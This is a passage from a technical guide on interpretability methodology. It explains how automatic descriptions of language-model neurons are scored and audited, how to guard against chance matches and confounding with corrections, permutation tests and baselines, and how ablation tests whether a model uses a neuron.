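One practical reason to include top-activating excerpts is that random text rarely activates some neurons. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain an activation only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, the correlation between predicted and actual activations depends on small fluctuations that no description is meant to predict. A reliable score on random text would need many thousands of tokens per neuron, which takes a lot of computation when a large model has to make a prediction for each one.

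Including top examples reduces the compute needed for scoring, but a high score then shows only that the description can separate the neuron's strongest activations from ordinary text. It is weak evidence that the description fits moderate activations, which are much more numerous.

Bills and colleagues considered a different kind of score to be the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

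ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the neuron without affecting the output, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Computing this score requires running the model again for every description, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

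### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked whether a high correlation meant that a description was accurate. About 0.6% of all neurons, or roughly 1,700, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and they randomly chose 300 of these.

For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each into a sentence, and checked whether it activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. They checked the test sentences manually, found over 95% of them valid, and excluded the faulty or ambiguous ones.

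On average, only 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron (the neuron's recall), and 50% of the neuron's activations fit the description (its precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of the activation. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired neurons with descriptions at random.

The neuron for "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

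The audit counted any activation above zero. This probably makes precision look worse than a higher threshold would, because a faint response to an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one, but it makes recall look better. The more serious result is therefore that over a third of the phrases that fit the description produced no positive activation. Recall might still be higher in ordinary text, since GPT-3.5's list gives rare and common phrases the same weight.

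Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score at least 0.8. The score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can affect the score only if one of the excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always score as well as the correct one.

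They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. They selected neurons whose descriptions mentioned a concept such as numbers or verbs, replaced their activations with those from a different sentence, and checked whether the output changed to match. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose recorded activations matched the concept closely had much more effect, so the activations held useful information that the descriptions left out.

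### Descriptions of Llama-3.1's neurons

Choi and colleagues built on this procedure to describe the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described positive and negative activations separately because the neurons are gated. For each sign, a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained for the task wrote 25 descriptions, and they kept the one that scored best on held-out text. They also trained a small Llama model to do the simulation. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

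Writing many descriptions helps because their quality varies so much. Five early attempts for neuron 8883 in layer 31, all based on its top examples, scored as follows:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
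| Technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, a member of the team described 100 randomly chosen neurons. This person had written the highest-scoring descriptions among four experts in a trial, and could revise each description after seeing its score. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the human ones 0.55.

These numbers are correlations, like those of Bills and colleagues, so 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the predictions were right. Choi and colleagues calculated them over all the tokens in 25 held-out passages per neuron, 20 top-activating and five random. The proportion of top-activating passages was even higher than in Bills and colleagues' work, so the scores are even weaker evidence of how well the descriptions work on ordinary text.

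The choice of simulator also has a large effect on the score. This simulator had been trained on descriptions from a similar automatic system, which may have favoured the automatic descriptions. With a larger Llama model that lacked this training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34 for the human ones, but changing the simulator affected the score about four times as much as changing the writer. Better descriptions alone therefore can't explain why the scores are higher than in 2023, particularly as the model and the text also differ.

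For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, the automatic description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. This gap is larger than the average gap of 0.06 between automatic and human descriptions, even though both descriptions name the same subject and differ mainly in the example words they list. The comparison is good evidence that automatic descriptions can score as well as those of a careful person, but weak evidence that they are more useful to a reader.

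Held-out text is also needed when choosing the best of 25 descriptions, because the winner will owe some of its score to luck. Choi and colleagues therefore chose the descriptions using one part of the corpus and made the human comparison on another. In a sample of 100 neurons, scores on the two parts differed by only 0.04 on average, so luck seems to have played a small role. Descriptions with the wrong breadth were a bigger problem in use. The team found that some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text unrelated to it.

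### Other ways to score a description

Simulation is still the most common test. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list 11 studies that use it. They point out that simulation relies on another model whose workings are also unknown, so a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing. The 11 studies also use different corpora, including web text, physics papers and chat logs, which is another reason not to compare their scores directly.

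*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) proposes simpler tasks, tested mainly on features of sparse autoencoders. In detection, a model receives a description and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether these are the tokens on which the feature is active. If a feature responds only to river banks, the description "the word 'bank'" could do well in fuzzing but worse in detection, because it specifies the right token but not the right context.

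Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the fastest form of simulation. The saving lets researchers test each description on more passages, and so on more of the activation range.

They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This supports using the tasks that need less compute, but the raters judged how well a description fitted particular passages, so they would hardly have marked down a description that also fits many passages on which the feature is inactive.

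The tasks reduce activations to "active" or "inactive", which makes sense for autoencoder features because these features are zero on nearly all text. Many neurons are active far more often and at widely varying strengths, so their results depend heavily on the threshold for counting as "active".

Descriptions can also be tested on newly generated text, as Kopf and colleagues did with their cluster descriptions. SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, scores a description by the difference, in standard deviations, between the average activation on text written to fit it and the average on unrelated text. Generation works for properties that are rare in any corpus. However, a model asked for sarcastic text, for example, will tend to write obvious cases, and the neuron may behave differently on subtle ones.

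The table shows what each task does with a description of the wrong breadth.

| Task | Description too broad | Description too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random passages | Usually scores well, because random passages seldom contain the extra cases | Loses points only if the missing cases are among the top passages |
| Simulation on random passages alone | Loses points if there is enough text to contain the extra cases | Loses points if there is enough text to contain the missing cases |
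| Detection | Depends on the choice of non-activating passages | Loses points if the activating passages come from the whole range |
| Fuzzing | Loses points only if the wrongly marked tokens fit the description | Loses points if the activating passages come from the whole range |
| Generation | Loses points, because some of the new text doesn't activate the neuron | Scores well, because all the new text activates the neuron |

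Descriptions of polysemantic neurons are especially likely to be narrow, since a sentence that covers one of a neuron's meanings leaves out the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore write a separate description for each meaning. Testing each description on text generated from it would show that the description is correct, but not that the set covers every meaning.

### How the choice of passages changes the score

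Suppose a neuron responds to the names of all twelve months, most strongly to June, July and August. A detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, and each activating passage contains one month. The scoring model makes no mistakes. Some other date or time, such as "Tuesday" or "5 pm", appears in one in ten non-activating passages when they are chosen at random, and in all of them when they are near misses. The table gives the share of correct answers.

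| Description | Top activating passages, random others | Activating passages from the whole range, random others | Activating passages from the whole range, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Months" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "June, July and August" (too narrow) | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| "Dates and times" (too broad) | 95% | 95% | 50% |

For the same neuron and descriptions, the ranking depends on the passages used for scoring. With top passages, the narrow description scores the same as the correct one. With passages from the whole range and random non-activating ones, the broad description looks nearly perfect and scores much higher than the narrow one. With near misses, the narrow description scores higher than the broad one.

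Non-activating passages are therefore as important as activating ones, but researchers usually give them less attention. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score uses activating passages from different parts of the activation range, but its non-activating passages just have random tokens marked. Random tokens rarely fit a description of anything specific, so a description that is too broad can easily pass this test. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the method for selecting non-activating examples needs improvement.

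They tested how the choice of activating examples affects the descriptions, using over 500 features and 100 activating passages for each, ten from every tenth of the activation range. Descriptions written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weaker activations than descriptions written from examples across the whole range, which were sometimes too broad to be informative. No choice of examples was best in every respect, and testing on top passages alone would have hidden how many weaker activations the descriptions based on top examples missed.

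### Which measures notice the wrong breadth

Even with suitable passages, the formula that turns the results into a score can fail to reveal an error. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 such formulas with two checks, on vision and language models. Both checks start with labels that show which inputs have the property a neuron responds to. The first randomly removes half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A useful formula should give a lower score in both cases.

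A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both real and idealised. The table shows the results for real neurons.

| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when there are extra labels | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activations that fit the description (precision) | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron (recall) | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
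| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| How often a fitting input activates the neuron more than another input does | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |

Cosine similarity, one version of the area under the precision–recall curve, and the overlap between the two sets of inputs also passed. Perhaps the most common test is to ask people whether a neuron's top examples fit its description. This measures only precision, so it can't detect a description that is too broad.

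Most scoring failures involve rare properties. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and a description fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 on which the neuron is inactive. Accuracy is still 99.9%, because the description correctly excludes nearly all the inactive passages. The extra matches lower F1 from 1 to 0.67 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. But if the test uses 25 top-activating passages and 25 random ones, there is a 97.5% chance that the random sample includes none of the extra 1,000, in which case the correlation stays at 1.

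The difference of means is unsuitable for choosing between descriptions of a fixed neuron because it favours narrow ones. It was fast and effective in the search by Gurnee and colleagues, but they were looking for a neuron to match a fixed label.

A further test in the paper used units with known correct descriptions, such as the output units of image classifiers, to check whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 on all inputs and 0.66 on top and random inputs, where 1 is perfect.

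These checks are minimum requirements. They use accurate labels, so a measure that passes them can still mislead when a simulator misreads the description. Human raters are an alternative, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that existing crowdsourced tests are noisy and costly, and that they are unreliable because they typically cover only the highest activations. They propose two techniques to make broader tests affordable.

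An analyst with limited resources can estimate precision and recall from two separate samples of held-out text. For precision, the analyst randomly samples the neuron's activations above a stated threshold and counts how many occur on text that fits the description. For recall, the analyst randomly samples text that fits the description, whether or not the neuron responds to it, and counts how often the neuron is active. Neither sample has to cover the large amount of text where the description doesn't apply and the neuron is inactive.

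For the invented neuron, if the months are equally common and make up a fifth of all dates and times, the results would be:

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Months" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "June, July and August" | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| "Dates and times" | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

The two errors are now easy to tell apart, and each can guide a revision of the description. The difficult part is finding the sample for recall. A keyword search is enough to find mentions of months, but for a concept such as sarcasm, a person or a model would first have to label a large amount of text. Having a model write the sample, as Huang and colleagues did, is quicker, but recall is then measured only on the kinds of examples the model produces.

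## Telling a real pattern from chance and confounding

An analyst who tries enough labels on enough neurons will find some that match by chance. Other labels match because the property they describe usually occurs with something else, such as rare words or a particular topic, and the neuron responds to that instead. Testing on more independent text helps rule out chance matches but doesn't remove confounding.

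### How many matches chance produces

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of spots tested in the brain, so it found some that seemed to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts this study and reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations have a p-value below 0.05, although according to the paper they probably wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests.

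A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real pattern exists. Testing each of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons against 300 labels gives 29.5 million pairs. If no label were related to any neuron, about 295,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.01, an average of three per neuron. If the labels were also independent, about 95% of neurons would have at least one such pair, so an analyst could give nearly every neuron a "significant" name by chance.

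The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, a pair's p-value must be below 0.05 / 29.5 million, or 1.7 in a billion. The observed difference then has to be about six standard errors from zero, compared with two for a single test.

This is stricter than necessary if the analyst can accept a few false matches in a long list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false matches. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at rank k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k / (number of tests), and accepts the first k pairs. For example, if 10,000 pairs have p-values below 1.7 in 100,000, chance would account for about 500 of them, or 5%.

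Both corrections assume that the analyst counts every test, including informal ones. Gurnee and colleagues wrote their several hundred tests for GPT-2 after inspecting many of the neurons by hand. That is a sensible way to find families of neurons, but a p-value computed on the same text would not account for the labels they decided not to test because of what they saw. Labels chosen after inspection need new text for a fair test.

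Near-duplicate neurons also make a result look better supported than it is. The same team found 105 neurons that responded to the beginning-of-text marker. Ten near-duplicates that match a label provide little more evidence than one, because the same accident in the text would affect all ten.

### Why effect size matters more with millions of tokens

With a large corpus, the problem is usually that almost every correlation is statistically significant. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√N for N independent tokens. With 100 million such tokens, a correlation of 0.0006 is six standard errors from zero and passes the Bonferroni threshold. But the label then explains less than a millionth of the neuron's variance, since that share is the square of the correlation.

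Real text contains many differences of this size. Plural nouns are slightly more common in some kinds of document, documents differ in length, and a neuron unrelated to plurals may respond very slightly to document type or length. The p-value is then correct, since the association exists, but it is not useful for understanding the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking their labels by reduction in variance, which is an effect size. It is best to choose a minimum effect size before the search and to report the activation frequencies on positive and negative examples alongside it.

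Effect sizes also need replication, because the best score in a search is partly due to chance. Suppose none of 98,304 independent neurons is related to a label. Over 1,000 independent documents, the strongest correlation between any neuron and the label would still typically be about 0.14. On 1,000 new documents, the same neuron's correlation would usually be within 0.06 of zero.

Replicating a match in new documents shows that it wasn't luck, and replicating it in another corpus shows that it wasn't specific to one kind of text. Replication in a second model is an even stronger test, but few developers release several versions of a model trained from different random starting points. In the GPT-2 study, the correlation of a neuron's best match varied little across the four other models. The highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for the universal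 neurons. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model therefore usually had one in the others.

### Tokens from one document are not independent

The calculations above treat tokens as independent, but a neuron's activations cluster within documents. Labels cluster too, and a label such as "medical" applies to a whole document.

Suppose each document has 500 tokens and activations in the same document have a correlation of 0.1. Under the formula for clustered samples from the discussion of corpus size, the variance of an average is then about 51 times what it would be for independent tokens, and its standard error is about seven times as large. If an analyst treats the tokens as independent and tests a document-level label that is unrelated to the neuron, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive 78% of the time. About 40% of unrelated pairs would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

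A permutation test avoids the problem by shuffling labels between documents and leaving each document intact:

1. Average the neuron's activation over each document.
2. Calculate the observed score, such as the difference between the average for labelled documents and the average for the rest.
3. Shuffle the labels among the documents and calculate the score again. Repeat this B times.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed one, and calculate

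p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffled scores reach the observed score, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this formula and notes that the test is valid for any number of shuffles, B, but that p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048.

The number of documents also limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose three legal documents have average activations of 5, 4 and 3, and three others have averages of 2, 1 and 0. There are 20 ways to label three of the six documents "legal", and only the real labelling makes the legal group's average at least 3 higher than the other group's. The p-value is therefore 0.05, however many tokens the documents contain.

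Labels such as "plural noun" change from token to token, so the analyst can't shuffle one label per document. One option is to take a passage of equal length from each document and give each passage the whole label sequence of another. This keeps the labels clustered. It also keeps their positions, so a neuron that responds only to position would match the shuffled labels as well as the real ones.

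If the corpus has several sources, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each source. Otherwise a neuron that responds to code would appear to match any label common in code. Labels for documents from the same website or author may also need to be shuffled as a block, because these documents, like tokens within a document, tend to be correlated.

The same shuffles can correct for the size of the search. Reaching a p-value of 1.7 in a billion for a single neuron-label pair would take about 590 million shuffles. Recording the highest score among all 98,304 neurons in each shuffle, and comparing the best real score with these maxima, takes far fewer. It also accounts for near-duplicate neurons automatically. Only the labels then need a Bonferroni correction. With 300 labels, this requires a p-value of about 1 in 6,000, so 5,999 shuffles per label are enough.

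### Baselines and what each one rules out

A null baseline is the result a procedure gives when no real pattern exists. Shuffling the labels provides one. Other baselines remove something else and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, so each rules out a different explanation.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages in place of top examples | Readers find a theme in any list | Any direction would give a readable list |
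| Random directions or rotated neurons | Any mixture of neurons would do as well | The neuron responds to something that accompanies the property |
| Labels shuffled by document | The match is luck, including luck from a large search | The same |
| Control task | The classifier has memorised individual words | The property can be read from the neurons, but they don't specialise in it |
| Untrained model | The text and the architecture produce the pattern without any training | The trained neuron responds to something that accompanies the property |

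Random passages are the baseline for human readers. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, pairs of readers agreed on a pattern in 14% of the sets of random passages. Random directions are a useful second baseline, because their lists of top examples were just as readable as those of neurons. The rotated neurons used to calculate excess correlation are the same kind of baseline. On some measures, such as kurtosis, a neuron can easily beat random directions just by being sparse. A random mixture of thousands of neurons has activations close to a normal distribution, so it will rarely match the kurtosis of a neuron that is usually inactive and occasionally very active.

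Control tasks test whether a classifier could have succeeded by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in 2019, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes it. The analyst gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. No rule of grammar can predict that "dog" gets label A and "run" gets label B, so a classifier can only learn the labels word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A classifier with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only five percentage points, so memorisation could explain most of its success.

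A threshold on a single neuron can't memorise many words, but a search over thousands of neurons can still find one that scores well by detecting a single common word. Suppose each word is randomly given a fixed label, and the positive words make up 10% of all tokens, half of which are "the". A neuron that detects "the" would have perfect precision and 50% recall for this random label, an F1 of 0.67. It could score as highly for "determiner", a real category in which "the" is also very common. Shuffling labels token by token would hide the problem, since "the" would no longer have a consistent label.

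### Patterns in untrained models

A pattern may also come from the text and the architecture, without the model having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with features of sparse autoencoders, not neurons. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three randomised versions: the model as it was before training, one with random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, and one that kept the trained token vectors but randomised everything else. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

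For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features and took the fuzzing test on marked tokens. Scores for the trained and untrained versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while scores for the control were near chance. The gap between trained and untrained versions was wider in the smallest models.

The control suggests that this happens because even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Features from the untrained models activated on words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". A description of such a feature can be accurate and deserve its high score, even though the feature doesn't reflect anything the language model learned in training. Other descriptions attribute far too much meaning to a single word. One feature was described as being about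 people or entities with authority over something, although in all its published examples it activated on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did distinguish the trained models from the untrained ones. For each feature, they calculated what share of the total activation in its top examples fell on each distinct token, then took the entropy of those shares. The entropy is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. It rose in later layers of the trained models and tended to be lower in the untrained ones. In the untrained models, features whose activation was spread over many tokens usually had poor descriptions, but the trained model had some that were well described. High scores on such features are better evidence of learning than a high average score.

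Neurons may well behave similarly, since a model with random weights scored almost as high as trained neurons in Ye and colleagues' automatic test. Reporting token entropy next to a description's score would take almost no extra work, because the per-token averages already contain most of the information needed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. It studies classifiers and regressions that use a whole layer, rather than single neurons or autoencoder features. It trains one of these on the real model and one on each of 100 copies with new random weights, then applies the permutation formula with the random copies in place of shuffled labels.

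| Task | Trained model compared with guessing | Trained model compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT, 1,000 sentences) | Better in every layer | No layer clearly better |
| Part of speech (BERT, 500 sentences) | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Much better, even with token vectors alone | Better by the final layers |

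The sentiment result means that beating chance on this task is not evidence that BERT's layers compute sentiment. Words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment of most reviews, and the average of a sentence's vectors preserves information about which words occurred even if the layers are random. The result doesn't rule out that BERT has learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over random copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference.

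In the place-name test, using guessing as the baseline can exaggerate how much the trained layers learned. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and 38% could still be predicted after the vectors passed through random layers. Only what the trained layers add to this reflects something they learned. The copies with random layers kept the trained token vectors. If the analyst randomises those too, the trained model could score better entirely because of its token vectors.

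To apply the test to neurons, the analyst would repeat the whole search in each random copy and record the best neuron's score. If the best neuron in the trained model scores higher than the best neuron in each of the 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A neuron that fails the test may still have an accurate label, but its score provides no evidence that the model learned the pattern in training.

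### Separating a property from its usual companions

None of these baselines shows that a neuron responds to the property rather than to something that accompanies it. Suppose a neuron seems to respond to people's names but actually responds to rare words, which make up 80% of the name tokens in the corpus and 10% of other tokens.

| Tokens | Activation frequency on names | Activation frequency on other tokens |
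|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 30% | 30% |
| Common words | 5% | 5% |
| All | 25% | 7.5% |

Overall, the neuron is active over three times as often on names, and this would replicate in any amount of similar text. Dividing the tokens into groups by word frequency, known as stratifying, makes the difference disappear. To summarise the groups in one number, the analyst can calculate

adjusted difference = Σ w_s × (average on positives in group s − average on negatives in group s)

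where w_s is the share of all positives that fall in group s. The adjusted difference here is 0, compared with a raw difference of 17.5 percentage points.

Matching achieves the same thing by pairing each positive with a negative that has the same companion values. It is more practical when there are few positives, and it also provides pairs to read side by side. Several companions come up again and again:

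| Companion | How it misleads | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | A neuron for "the" looks like one for determiners | Compare the same token with and without the property, such as "run" as a noun and as a verb |
| Position | Titles and greetings come first | Compare tokens at similar positions |
| Passage length | Longer passages have higher peak activations | Cut all passages to the same length |
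| Word frequency | Names and technical terms are mostly rare | Compare tokens within frequency bands |
| Topic | Passive verbs may be more common in scientific text | Compare tokens within the same document |

Longer passages are more likely to contain an activation by chance. If a neuron is active on a random 1% of tokens, 18% of 20-token passages contain an activation, compared with 87% of 200-token passages. Any property that is more common in long passages would therefore seem to activate the neuron.

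Comparing tokens within one document is especially useful because it holds the topic, author, language and source constant. It doesn't work for properties of whole documents, such as being in French. Those require documents that differ in the property and little else, such as the translated sentences that Verma and colleagues used.

Holding every possible confounder constant at once is rarely possible. Five confounders with four levels each give 1,024 groups, most of which would contain no positive examples or no negative ones. It seems best to start with the confounders that have the highest label scores for the neuron. If the neuron scores higher for "rare word" than for "name", word frequency is the obvious one to hold constant.

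Some features that occur alongside a property are also part of it. French and English tokens that match exactly are mostly names, numbers and punctuation, so matching on token identity would remove nearly everything that makes a text French. No comparison can separate "contains a digit" from token identity, because the token determines the label. A neuron that activates on tokens containing digits may respond to digits in general or to a list of particular tokens, and the only way to tell is to check whether it also responds to rare tokens that contain digits.

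### Do ranking methods find the same neurons?

To compare methods that rank neurons by their relevance to a property, researchers often train a classifier on each ranking's top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. They studied the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in multilingual BERT, not feed-forward neurons. Their tests covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer, using nine languages and grammatical properties such as tense and gender.

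They compared three rankings. One used the weights of a linear classifier, and another used a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations and adds the most helpful coordinate at each step. The third, called Probeless, used only the difference of means. They also tried the reverse of each ranking and a random order, and tested every ranking with both classifiers.

In almost half the cases, good rankings beat random ones, which beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one classifier using a random or even a reversed ranking did better than the other using its own best ranking. Anyone who compared the ranking methods using only each method's own classifier would have concluded that the worse ranking was better. The normal-distribution classifier was often more accurate but less selective, so part of its advantage came from memorising words.

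The solution is to compare rankings with the same classifier. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the normal-distribution method's ranking was best for small sets of coordinates and the linear method's ranking was best for larger sets. For a given classifier, the top coordinates in each ranking usually beat a random selection. So the rankings contain real information, but a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how much.

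*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can identify parts of speech accurately even from randomly chosen coordinates of BERT. With 30 random coordinates, its accuracy was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. With 100, it was 92%, compared with 95% to 98% for coordinates that four ranking methods selected.

They therefore proposed judging methods by how well they agree, assuming that coordinates found by several methods are more likely to be informative. For six methods and three models, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 coordinates and measured overlap as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The table shows each method's average overlap with the others for parts of speech in BERT.

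| Method | Average overlap with other methods |
|---|---|
| Difference of means (Probeless) | 0.269 |
| Linear classifier, mixed penalty on weights | 0.258 |
| Linear classifier, penalty that favours few neurons | 0.240 |
| Linear classifier, penalty that spreads weight over many neurons | 0.177 |
| Overlap between high activations and the property | 0.156 |
| Classifier that assumes normal distributions | 0.086 |
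| Random selection | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues report that methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this is true only of the pairs that agree most, such as the difference of means and the mixed penalty (66%). For two lists of 50, an overlap of 0.269 means about 21 shared coordinates, far more than expected by chance, but one method will still select many neurons that another would leave out.

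Agreement between methods is weak evidence that a neuron ranking is right. Two of the linear classifiers use nearly the same penalty, so counting both gives that approach extra weight, a risk that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The method that agrees least with the others gave the best ranking for small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's tests. It adds neurons one at a time, so it tends to skip those that duplicate an earlier choice, which the other methods may include. If names are mostly rare words, all six methods can agree on neurons that respond to rare words rather than to names.

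### Checklist

- Count every neuron and label in the search, including labels rejected after a quick look, and correct for the total.
- Set a minimum effect size in advance, and report it with the number of documents as well as tokens.
- Shuffle labels by document, within each source.
- Run the whole search on shuffled labels and on an untrained model, and compare the best scores.
- Use a control task for any classifier that combines several neurons.
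- List the property's likely companions, and stratify or match on the most plausible ones.
- Compare rankings with the same classifier, and check whether a second ranking method also finds the neuron.
- Repeat the final test once on documents that played no part in the search.

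## Checking whether the model uses what the neuron responds to

A neuron can activate on French text in every test and still contribute nothing to how the model handles French. Later layers may not use the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, another neuron may cancel that vector, or the vector may have an effect largely unrelated to French. The recorded activations would look the same in all three cases.

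In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that activates mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. This suggests that the unit helps complete phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a description of the activating text alone would miss. The audit by Huang and colleagues also suggests that descriptions can miss a neuron's effect on outputs, since neurons with a concept in their description mostly affected related outputs no more than random neurons did.

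The two main ways to check what a neuron does are to change its activation and see how the output changes, and to calculate from its weights which next tokens it promotes.

### Removing a neuron's contribution

Ablation compares two runs of the model on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and record its loss at each position, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
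2. Run it again with the neuron's activation fixed at zero or at its mean.
3. Compare the average rise in loss on text that has the property with the rise on other text.
4. Repeat the procedure with random neurons from the same layer.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is simpler, but zero can be an abnormal value for that neuron. If the activation is always between 1.9 and 2.1, later layers have adapted to a nearly constant contribution. Setting it to zero removes that constant and may raise the loss on all texts, even though the neuron hardly distinguishes one text from another. Fixing it at 2 removes only the variation, which is the part that could carry information about the text.

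The mean depends on the corpus. For a French neuron, using the mean over French text would leave much of the French signal in place and add it to English text, so a mean over mixed text is better. If a neuron is nearly always inactive, its mean is close to zero, so replacing its activation with the mean or with zero gives almost the same result.

Ablating random neurons shows how much damage any ablation would do. These neurons should be active about as often as the candidate on the relevant text and contribute vectors of similar size, because removing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Suppose ablating a candidate neuron raises the loss on French text by 2%. If ablating a matched random neuron raises it by 0.1%, the candidate clearly matters more than most. If ablating a matched random neuron raises it by 1.8%, the model needs many neurons to process French, and the candidate matters about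 as much as the others.

### Context neurons in Pythia

In their study of Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to test context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage, such as being in French. They expected such properties to have their own neurons. The properties affect so many tokens that errors from sharing a neuron would significantly worsen the model's predictions. Several can also apply to the same text, which makes them harder to store in superposition than two-word phrases.

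The team found candidate neurons by averaging activations over passages, then checked them on individual tokens. Their detailed examples are three neurons, one each for French, Go code and US patent office documents.

For each token in the vocabulary, the team compared a neuron's activations in different kinds of text, and found that the Go neuron responds to "return" only in Go code. They suggest that such neurons help to disambiguate tokens, which would be useful for prediction because the code that follows "return" differs between Go and Python.

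To test whether the model relies on these neurons, they fixed each one at zero on every token. The loss rose clearly on the kind of text the neuron responds to and hardly at all elsewhere. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

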